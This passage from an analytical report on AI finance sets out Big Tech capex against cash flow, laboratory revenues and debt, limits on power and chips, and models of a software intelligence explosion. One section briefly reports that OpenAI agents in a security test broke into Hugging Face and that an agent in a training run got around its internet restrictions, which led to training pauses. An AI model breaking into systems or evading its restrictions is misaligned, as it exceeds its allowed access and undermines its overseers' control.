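In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure (capex) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses generate before investment. Since early 2023, capex had grown by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. If both trends continued, the companies' combined capex would exceed their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

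In the first nine months of the year, the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex, more than the $542.9 billion they generated in cash, according to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Capex probably overtook cash generation in the third quarter, when Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together fell about $45 billion short and Microsoft's surplus covered less than half of that shortfall.

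The trend was less accurate for individual companies. It projected that Alphabet would cross in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both had a shortfall well before then. A single quarter can be misleading, though. Alphabet had just paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up a stock of its own chips (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*).

The companies filled the gap by borrowing, selling shares and returning less money to shareholders. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and Alphabet raised $29 billion of debt and $12.4 billion from share sales. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bonds since 2017, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). The five companies also cut purchases of their own shares by 83%, to $13.6 billion. They can't save much more that way, so further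 growth has to come mainly from new money.

If capex and cash flow both come to about $750 billion in 2026 and then keep growing at Epoch AI's rates, capex would exceed cash flow by about $350 billion in 2027 and $1 trillion in 2028. The largest share sale in history, Anthropic's, closed on 20 November. The company itself received about $118 billion before fees, based on the share numbers that Anthropic (2026) announced plus a $26 billion private placement. To cover the gap, the five technology companies would need to raise about three times that amount in 2027 and nearly nine times in 2028.

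Investors are already more cautious. The credit rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta's rating from stable to negative because of uncertainty about the company's capital spending, according to Expansión's *La IA no es un negocio rentable* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell 12% on 29 October, their worst day ever, partly because searches in Google's AI Mode bring in less advertising money, according to Love and Soper's *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (2026). To some extent, then, AI is reducing the advertising income that funds AI spending.

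If lenders and shareholders refused to supply any more money, capex could still grow in line with cash flow, at about 23% a year. With chips improving by 30% a year, companies' annual purchases of computing power would grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. That would be a considerable slowdown, but much less severe than under the flat budget in the first section's example.

### What the laboratories earn, and whose credit they use

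The evidence on revenue is much better for Anthropic than for OpenAI, which doesn't publish accounts.

| | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in the first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue at the end of October 2026 | $81 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, operating loss in the first half of 2026 | $0.7 billion | Company filing |
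| Anthropic, cash flow in the first half of 2026 | +$3.9 billion | A blogger's reading of the filing |
| OpenAI, operating loss in 2025 | $20.9 billion | Leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue in autumn 2026 | $50 billion, or nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |

The $50 billion figure comes from one person who spoke to Reuters, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The same person said OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, but Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had already reported nearly $70 billion in September. One of the figures may be wrong, or they may measure different things. OpenAI's operating loss is only a rough guide to how much cash the company burns, because the loss includes non-cash costs such as shares given to staff.

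Even at the higher figure, OpenAI probably needs outside money. Its compute commitments for 2026 are about $50 billion, and because its revenue grew during the year, it will have collected much less than the annualised figure.

Anthropic has more financial room. thezvi calculates that its cash flow was positive, and the share sale brought its cash to about $250 billion. Only $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). But the commitments total $900.9 billion, or eleven years of revenue at October's rate, and the five largest deals alone will eventually cost a quarter more each year than Anthropic's annual revenue at that rate. Anthropic can therefore afford its plans only if its revenue keeps growing.

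Lenders have so far been willing to bet on AI companies' future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before revenue took off. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of this guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Another $15.2 billion is for building five data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

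Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and lenders' willingness to take some risk on Anthropic alone supports this. But Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If Broadcom guaranteed the same amount for each gigawatt, its guarantees would eventually total as much as $600 billion, and lenders would have less reason to trust them. Google's guarantees also depend on a company that now spends more than it brings in. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic and its guarantors would get into financial trouble at the same time.

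On a panel that The Information organised, executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda discussed the opposite view, that capital rather than compute is becoming the main bottleneck. These companies are much smaller than Google or Amazon and pay more to borrow, so capital could be the main bottleneck for them while compute is the main bottleneck for the larger companies. A shortage of finance would affect companies like these first.

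### How many doublings are left?

Spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. US investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026. If investors would never let that share pass 10%, it could double about 2.8 more times (log₂(10/1.4)). With investment growing 70% a year and GDP 5%, the share doubles about every 17 months, so it would reach 10% in early 2030.

The growth rate of investment matters far more than the exact ceiling. Epoch AI suggests that if AI could do all US workers' jobs, compute spending could reach roughly the level of their pay, which is about 60% of GDP. That is six times as high as a 10% ceiling, but at the same growth rate, spending would reach it less than four years later. If investment grew only as fast as the technology companies' cash flow, it would not reach even 10% of GDP until about 2038.

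### What money cannot buy quickly

Power, chips, memory and buildings all take time to supply, and some already seem to be short. In April 2026, Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned in the third quarter because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, and that it cut its plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion for the same reason. That cut is only about 3%, so the delays are slowing Microsoft slightly.

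**Construction.** The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. The wait can be longer for a company without a site that has permits and a large grid connection. Anthropic's suppliers avoided this delay by using several developers that each already had a site with power.

**Power.** A new power station takes about three to five years from the decision to build it, but data centre developers have secured electricity faster, presumably by using spare grid capacity and installing gas turbines on site. The power capacity of the largest data centre site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year without much trouble, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him.

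Twenty gigawatts may soon be too little. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, put the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at up to $50 billion. At that price, the four largest spenders' capex of about $730 billion in 2026 would buy some 15 gigawatts if all of it went on AI. The industry expects about $1.3 trillion in 2027, which would buy 26. These figures suggest a possible shortage but don't forecast one, because some of the data centres will be outside the United States and some of the money will go on other things.

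**Chips and memory.** A new chip or memory factory usually takes at least two years to build and equip. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack and mount beside the processor, a step that needs its own factories. Patel expects memory to run short before power does. A Stanford course page names power as the current limit, based on annual growth of 15% in power capacity, 45% in chip production and 28% in memory bandwidth. But the 15% matches Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for all US data centres. Epoch AI expected the capacity used for AI to grow by about 47% a year, which would make memory the slowest of the three. There is little evidence to show whether memory or power will run short first.

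The leading laboratories still have room to outbid other users for chips, since most AI compute probably goes elsewhere, according to Epoch AI.

### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow.

| Possible limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
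|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many sites across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row reflects a limit on how much adding chips can shorten a run, since a network performs some steps in sequence. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first limit and chips the second. Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts.

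Two years later, Epoch AI's forecast for power looks accurate so far, and may have been too cautious. Epoch AI expected single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. In its September 2026 ranking of AI data centres, the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. If the power capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5 gigawatts in autumn 2028. Epoch AI also expected AI data centres in the United States to grow from about 3 gigawatts in 2023 to 30 in 2030. By July 2026, AI was already using tens of gigawatts worldwide.

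Chip supply looks manageable too. The study's central estimate was that 100 million H100 equivalents could be available for one training run in 2030. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its stock would need to grow about 2.3-fold a year to reach that number by the end of 2030.

Training runs are harder to check because leading companies rarely publish their size. If the largest run had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2025, and Grok 3 used slightly more. But the study estimated only what would be feasible. It assumed that a company might give 80% of its capacity to one run, whereas companies use much of their compute for experiments and customers. They could have enough power and chips to train a model that large in 2030 and still choose not to.

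The study did not examine investment decisions, which were the largest uncertainty at the time. By its estimate, developers would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, but four companies now spend more than that in one year.

### Why better algorithms can raise spending

In early 2025, Epoch AI argued that more efficient training methods would lead AI companies to buy more chips. Many commentators expected the opposite after DeepSeek-V3 matched some rival models on about a tenth of their training compute. Better methods make a large training run more worthwhile because it produces a more capable model. They also make AI services cheaper, and customers may buy so many more of them that total spending rises.

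Whether spending on AI rises as its price falls depends on how readily customers replace other things, especially human labour, with AI. We can again measure this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, here between AI and everything else in the economy. While AI is a small part of the economy, halving its price multiplies spending on it by about 2^(σ−1), so spending rises by 41% if σ is 1.5 and falls by 29% if σ is 0.5.

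As computing got cheaper, its share of US GDP first grew and then shrank. The price of a calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Until 2000, people bought so much more computing that its share of GDP rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1%. After the dot-com crash the share fell, although computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated. Someone who already has a good phone, for example, gains little from a second one.

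AI spending has so far behaved like spending on computing before 2000. Anthropic spent $2.01 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, and 55 cents a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic responded to this increase in revenue per dollar of compute by buying more compute, and its compute bill nearly quadrupled over the same year. Better algorithms explain only part of the increase, since larger training runs and better products also attracted customers.

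Research spending that improves the algorithms can raise revenue, which pays for more research. The earlier growth equation leaves out this effect. But if the next models were only slightly better, revenue might fall short of what investors expected, and research budgets would fall just when progress had become harder.

### Pausing with money in the bank

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

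In September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

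None of these decisions was due to a lack of money. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in the bank. It disclosed in its October prospectus that it had also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. However, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, because it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its research.

A short pause in research has a small effect compared with the amounts companies are adding to their budgets. If research effort doubles every year, stopping all research for two weeks has about the same effect as cutting the budget by 2.7%. For OpenAI, that is about $1.2 billion a year, based on the rough estimate of its research budget given earlier. Few companies could raise their budgets enough to make up for a pause of many months.

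A pause in the most important AI research doesn't necessarily reduce spending. A company that has rented chips still pays for them, and it can use them to serve customers or for research it considers safer. Spending could therefore keep rising during the pause.

### Which limit comes first?

The answer depends mainly on how much customers want AI and what it becomes able to do.

| Assumption | Probable first limit | When |
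|---|---|---|
| Demand keeps growing as in 2026 | Deliveries of data centres, memory and chips | Already, in places |
| Revenue growth slows, but companies keep to their plans | Lenders and shareholders, starting with the weakest borrowers | 2027 or 2028 |
| AI improves little beyond today's chatbots and coding tools | Demand from customers | Once most potential users have it |
| AI can replace most paid work | The size of the economy | The 2030s |
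| A serious accident or a failed safety test | A decision by companies or governments | At any time |

S&P expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and thinks their cash flow may not recover until 2029. A recovery requires either much higher revenue or slower growth in capital spending. People who expect a plateau, including Benjamin Todd, generally think growth in computing power will slow by about 2030.

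The companies' own plans for 2027 show no plateau. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that capex would be "meaningfully more" than in 2026, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). People who expected slower growth have also been wrong recently. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's average forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

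Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November above the planned price range, although the Nasdaq stock index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But the price they paid valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, while prospective buyers in early October had valued it at up to $2 trillion.

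## Does money still set the pace once AI systems do the research?

Money would still affect the pace, but mainly through the computing power a company already had when AI systems took over its research. Before that point, growing budgets affect how soon AI systems can take over. Current data don't show whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards on a fixed stock of chips. A rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that AI does not yet help AI research enough to sustain that acceleration, though its help is growing quickly.

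### When compute buys research labour

A company that wants more research labour today has to hire scarce experts. If an AI system could do a researcher's job, the company could run more copies of it on more chips instead. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough copies to do the daily work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies now employ thousands. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). The estimate divides that by the 500,000 or so tokens that models produced in attempts of up to eight hours at a test of AI research skills.

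At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a day of research would cost $5, and $10 billion a year would buy the work of about 5.5 million researchers. No salary budget could do that, because there aren't that many human AI researchers.

The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, an assumption that may be badly wrong at first. Forethought considers an early system that needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, and a company with little compute would gain hardly anything from the system.

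The AI workforce can also grow without new chips. If researchers halve the compute a model needs for the same work, the company can run twice as many copies, and those copies can look for the next improvement.

### The threshold

The AI workforce grows as software improves, but further improvements get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two systems.

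Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, so the first takes 2, the second 6 and the third 18. These doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Efficiency would then become infinite after eight months, which is impossible, so the example must break down before then.

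The general condition comes from the growth model described earlier, with A now the quality of the software:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

Once AI does all the research, effort is proportional to A, so E = kA, where k depends on how much compute the company has. Substituting this gives

growth rate of A = θ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the two examples, r is about 0.63 and 1.7.

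Progress can be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Forethought supposes that the first doubling of software takes a month, because so many AI researchers have just started work. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days.

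### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill give central estimates ranging from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a similar figure in a simulation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds an estimate and compares it with these.

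| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought, simulation | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

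Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates (a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That result depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, but most of the evidence discussed earlier put λ between 0.2 and 0.6. If λ is 0.4 and r stays the same, β is about 0.29. The tenfold acceleration then takes 30 doublings and about four and a half years, instead of 8.5 doublings and 17 months. Thirty doublings are a billionfold improvement, and software might reach its limits long before that.

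However, the 17-month figure excludes the jump in pace when the AI researchers start work. If research effort rose a thousandfold, research would immediately go about 16 times as fast with a λ of 0.4, or four times with a λ of 0.2. This jump could matter more than the acceleration that follows, provided the researchers had enough compute for their experiments.

### Fast compute growth in the data

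All the AI estimates come from a period when the compute available for AI research grew rapidly. If extra compute produced part of the progress, crediting all the progress to researchers makes the estimate of r too high. Chan and colleagues say that r would be lower than estimates from historical data if compute stopped growing, partly because some methods, such as the Transformer, help most in large training runs.

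A rough correction shows how much this could matter. If algorithms improved threefold each year while research staff grew 2.4-fold and compute grew 3.3-fold, counting only staff as effort would give r = ln 3 / ln 2.4, or about 1.25.

Suppose that compute makes up 60% of research effort, close to its share of Anthropic's research spending, and that σ is 1. Total effort grew about 2.9-fold a year, so r for all inputs together is about 1.03. But on a fixed stock of chips, only the remaining 40% of effort can grow with better software. That reduces r to 40% of 1.03, or about 0.4, which is below the threshold of 1. It would exceed 1 only if algorithms had improved more than about 14-fold a year. Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold, with a range that reaches 50-fold.

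The 40% figure is probably too low, because some of Anthropic's compute bill pays for Claude to do research and should count as labour. The right share for experiments is unknown, and so is σ, for which Whitfill and Wu found two incompatible values. Still, the correction is large enough to change the central estimate from an explosion to fading progress.

Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most count only improvements in the first stage of training, leaving out later training and the tools that AI systems use. A more capable AI might also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, just as a thousand average researchers may not replace a brilliant one.

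Some errors could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a field, and that count depends on where they drew the field's boundaries. The size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running a model, but most of the data measure the cost of training one. Economists have also tested these equations mostly on technologies that grew by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than an intelligence explosion would. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve them.

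### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The threshold calculation assumes that AI can already do every research task. Tadepalli asks what happens while people still do some of them, and distinguishes progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from progress in efficiency (how much work each unit of compute produces on those tasks).

A software intelligence explosion needs both the efficiency and the capability of AI systems to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company gets more and more AI labour for the tasks AI can do, but the remaining tasks still get done only as fast as people can do them. Capability gains alone would let AI take on more tasks, but a fixed amount of compute would have to be split among them, so each would get less.

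Tadepalli measures capability by comparing METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's test tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Capability progress and efficiency progress each have their own version of r, and both must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency.

When Tadepalli's simulations allow for uncertainty in all the inputs, an explosion occurs in 49% of them. Tadepalli points out that the simulations only cover the range of published figures, so this share isn't the probability of an explosion. The more useful finding is how much the result depends on the yearly gain in efficiency. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, while one occurs in 85% of those where it improves fastest.

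The model's main omission is experiment compute. Tadepalli also treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only a gain in efficiency, and combines growth rates from different years.

Tadepalli holds the stock of compute fixed, but companies are still adding to it. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year and efficiency growing 2.5-fold (Tadepalli's central estimate), the AI labour available for research grows about eightfold a year. New chips account for more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency falls just short of the threshold, continued spending could still keep the AI workforce growing.

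### What companies have measured

Anthropic's figures are the most detailed evidence of how much research AI already does. The share of the company's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. But writing code is only part of research. The figure given earlier, that Claude led 26% of research and development in August 2026, is broader. To calculate it, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the list of tasks or the individual scores.

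Tadepalli's model gives an idea of what 26% could achieve. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what people produce alone. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the limit is 2.2 when α is 26%, 5.9 when it is half, and about 370 when it is 90%. Duplicated work would reduce the effect on the pace of research further, to about 1.5 times with a λ of 0.5. Work that Claude leads is not quite the same as tasks that AI could do, so the comparison is loose. It is at least consistent with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

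Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to design its own successor without help does not exist yet and is not inevitable. It says the present trend leads there only "given enough compute". Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's latest models fail some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares how much AI progress has raised the productivity of AI research with how much a self-sustaining acceleration would require. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding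 agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain would raise productivity 2.4-fold, short of the fourfold rise required.

Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the gap wider. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising. Two of them wrote in a METR note that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

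Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, expects more gradual progress. He thinks AI will become reliable at many things it once rarely managed, but that much the same constraints will still apply to software work. The growth in Anthropic's 26% figure doesn't contradict him, because the remaining tasks could be the hardest to automate.

### Funding before the threshold

Below the threshold, feedback from AI makes growing budgets more valuable. To keep progress going at a steady rate, research effort has to keep growing, because ideas get harder to find. If better AI supplies a share s of that growth, the budget has to supply only the rest. The same budget growth can then sustain progress that is faster by a factor of

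1 / (1 − s)

Figures from Cunningham and colleagues put s at about 9/15, or 0.6. At that value, each percentage point of budget growth eventually supports 2.5 times as much progress as it would without help from AI. If s were 0.8, the factor would be five. The full effect takes time to build, and s is changing, so these multiples are unlikely to hold exactly for any company.

If budgets stopped growing at this stage, progress would slow, though more gradually than without AI. It would keep its pace without budget growth only once s reached 1. A company that believes it is close to that threshold has a strong reason to keep raising its budget, since a freeze could leave it just short.

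AI revenue can also pay for part of this growth. When Cunningham and colleagues include this in their model, the strengths of the research loop and the financial loops add up. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, the financial loops need to supply the remaining 0.4 for progress to accelerate without outside investors. The financial loops are slower because it takes time to turn revenue into working data centres.

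Revenue would help less if AI became much better at improving algorithms but not at the work customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. Investors would then have to pay for more compute based only on research results.

### What a research dollar would buy

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much progress a research budget buys when it is divided optimally between people and machines. At any given moment, doubling the budget doubles the pace of progress. This effect is larger than in the earlier estimates because he leaves out duplicated work and assumes that extra spending doesn't raise wages or prices. These assumptions suit a single laboratory better than a whole industry.

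Better AI raises the progress per dollar, but the tasks it can't do limit the gain. Jones uses an example in which σ is 0.5, a value he considers typical of scientific fields, and machines take a third of research spending. Making those machines infinitely good at what they already do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people do now, however capable it is. If it took over 80% of those tasks, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive to reach the same speed.

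The same formula applies to an AI laboratory. If experiments and training take 60% of its budget and AI makes all other work almost free, the laboratory would shift its whole budget to experiments and training. Progress per dollar would rise 2.8 times if σ is 0.5, or about 21 times if σ is 0.83. AI researchers interviewed by Forethought gave a similar range. They expected progress to become 2 to 20 times faster and saw experiments as the bottleneck.

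In Jones's model, doubling the budget still doubles the pace of progress once AI systems do the research. An extra dollar would buy 2.8 to 21 times as much progress as before, so funding would matter more to the speed of research, as long as the money could buy compute.

### Compute after the threshold

Once r is above 1, progress accelerates without new chips, but the stock of chips still affects how fast. In the earlier equation, compute enters through k^λ. Twice the compute from the start makes research 2.6 times as fast with a λ of 1.40, or 1.3 times as fast with a λ of 0.4. In the first case, the company would reach the software level that took 17 months in about six and a half months. In the second, it would reach the level that took four and a half years in about three years and five months.

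A company that stopped buying chips would also lose the progress that larger training runs bring. Forethought's simulation assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. On that assumption, software would have to improve twice as fast as it does now to keep AI progressing at today's pace.

The acceleration might also end early. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that step's compute to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect short growth spurts like this, because AI will probably improve some parts of training much more than others. Long training runs could also delay progress, although companies can improve an existing model without training a new one.

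Whether new money arrives in time depends on how long the acceleration lasts. A large data centre might take almost two years to build. If progress became ten times as fast within 17 months, a data centre ordered at the start would open too late to make much difference, and the speed would depend on compute bought beforehand. If the same acceleration took four and a half years, companies could build several rounds of new data centres while it was under way.

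A company that wanted to speed up its research could use the compute that now serves customers, but it would lose revenue. Anthropic already uses at least two-thirds of its compute for purposes other than serving customers, so moving the rest would increase its research compute by at most about half. Renting chips from other companies could add much more, but the price would depend on how many rivals were trying to rent the same chips.
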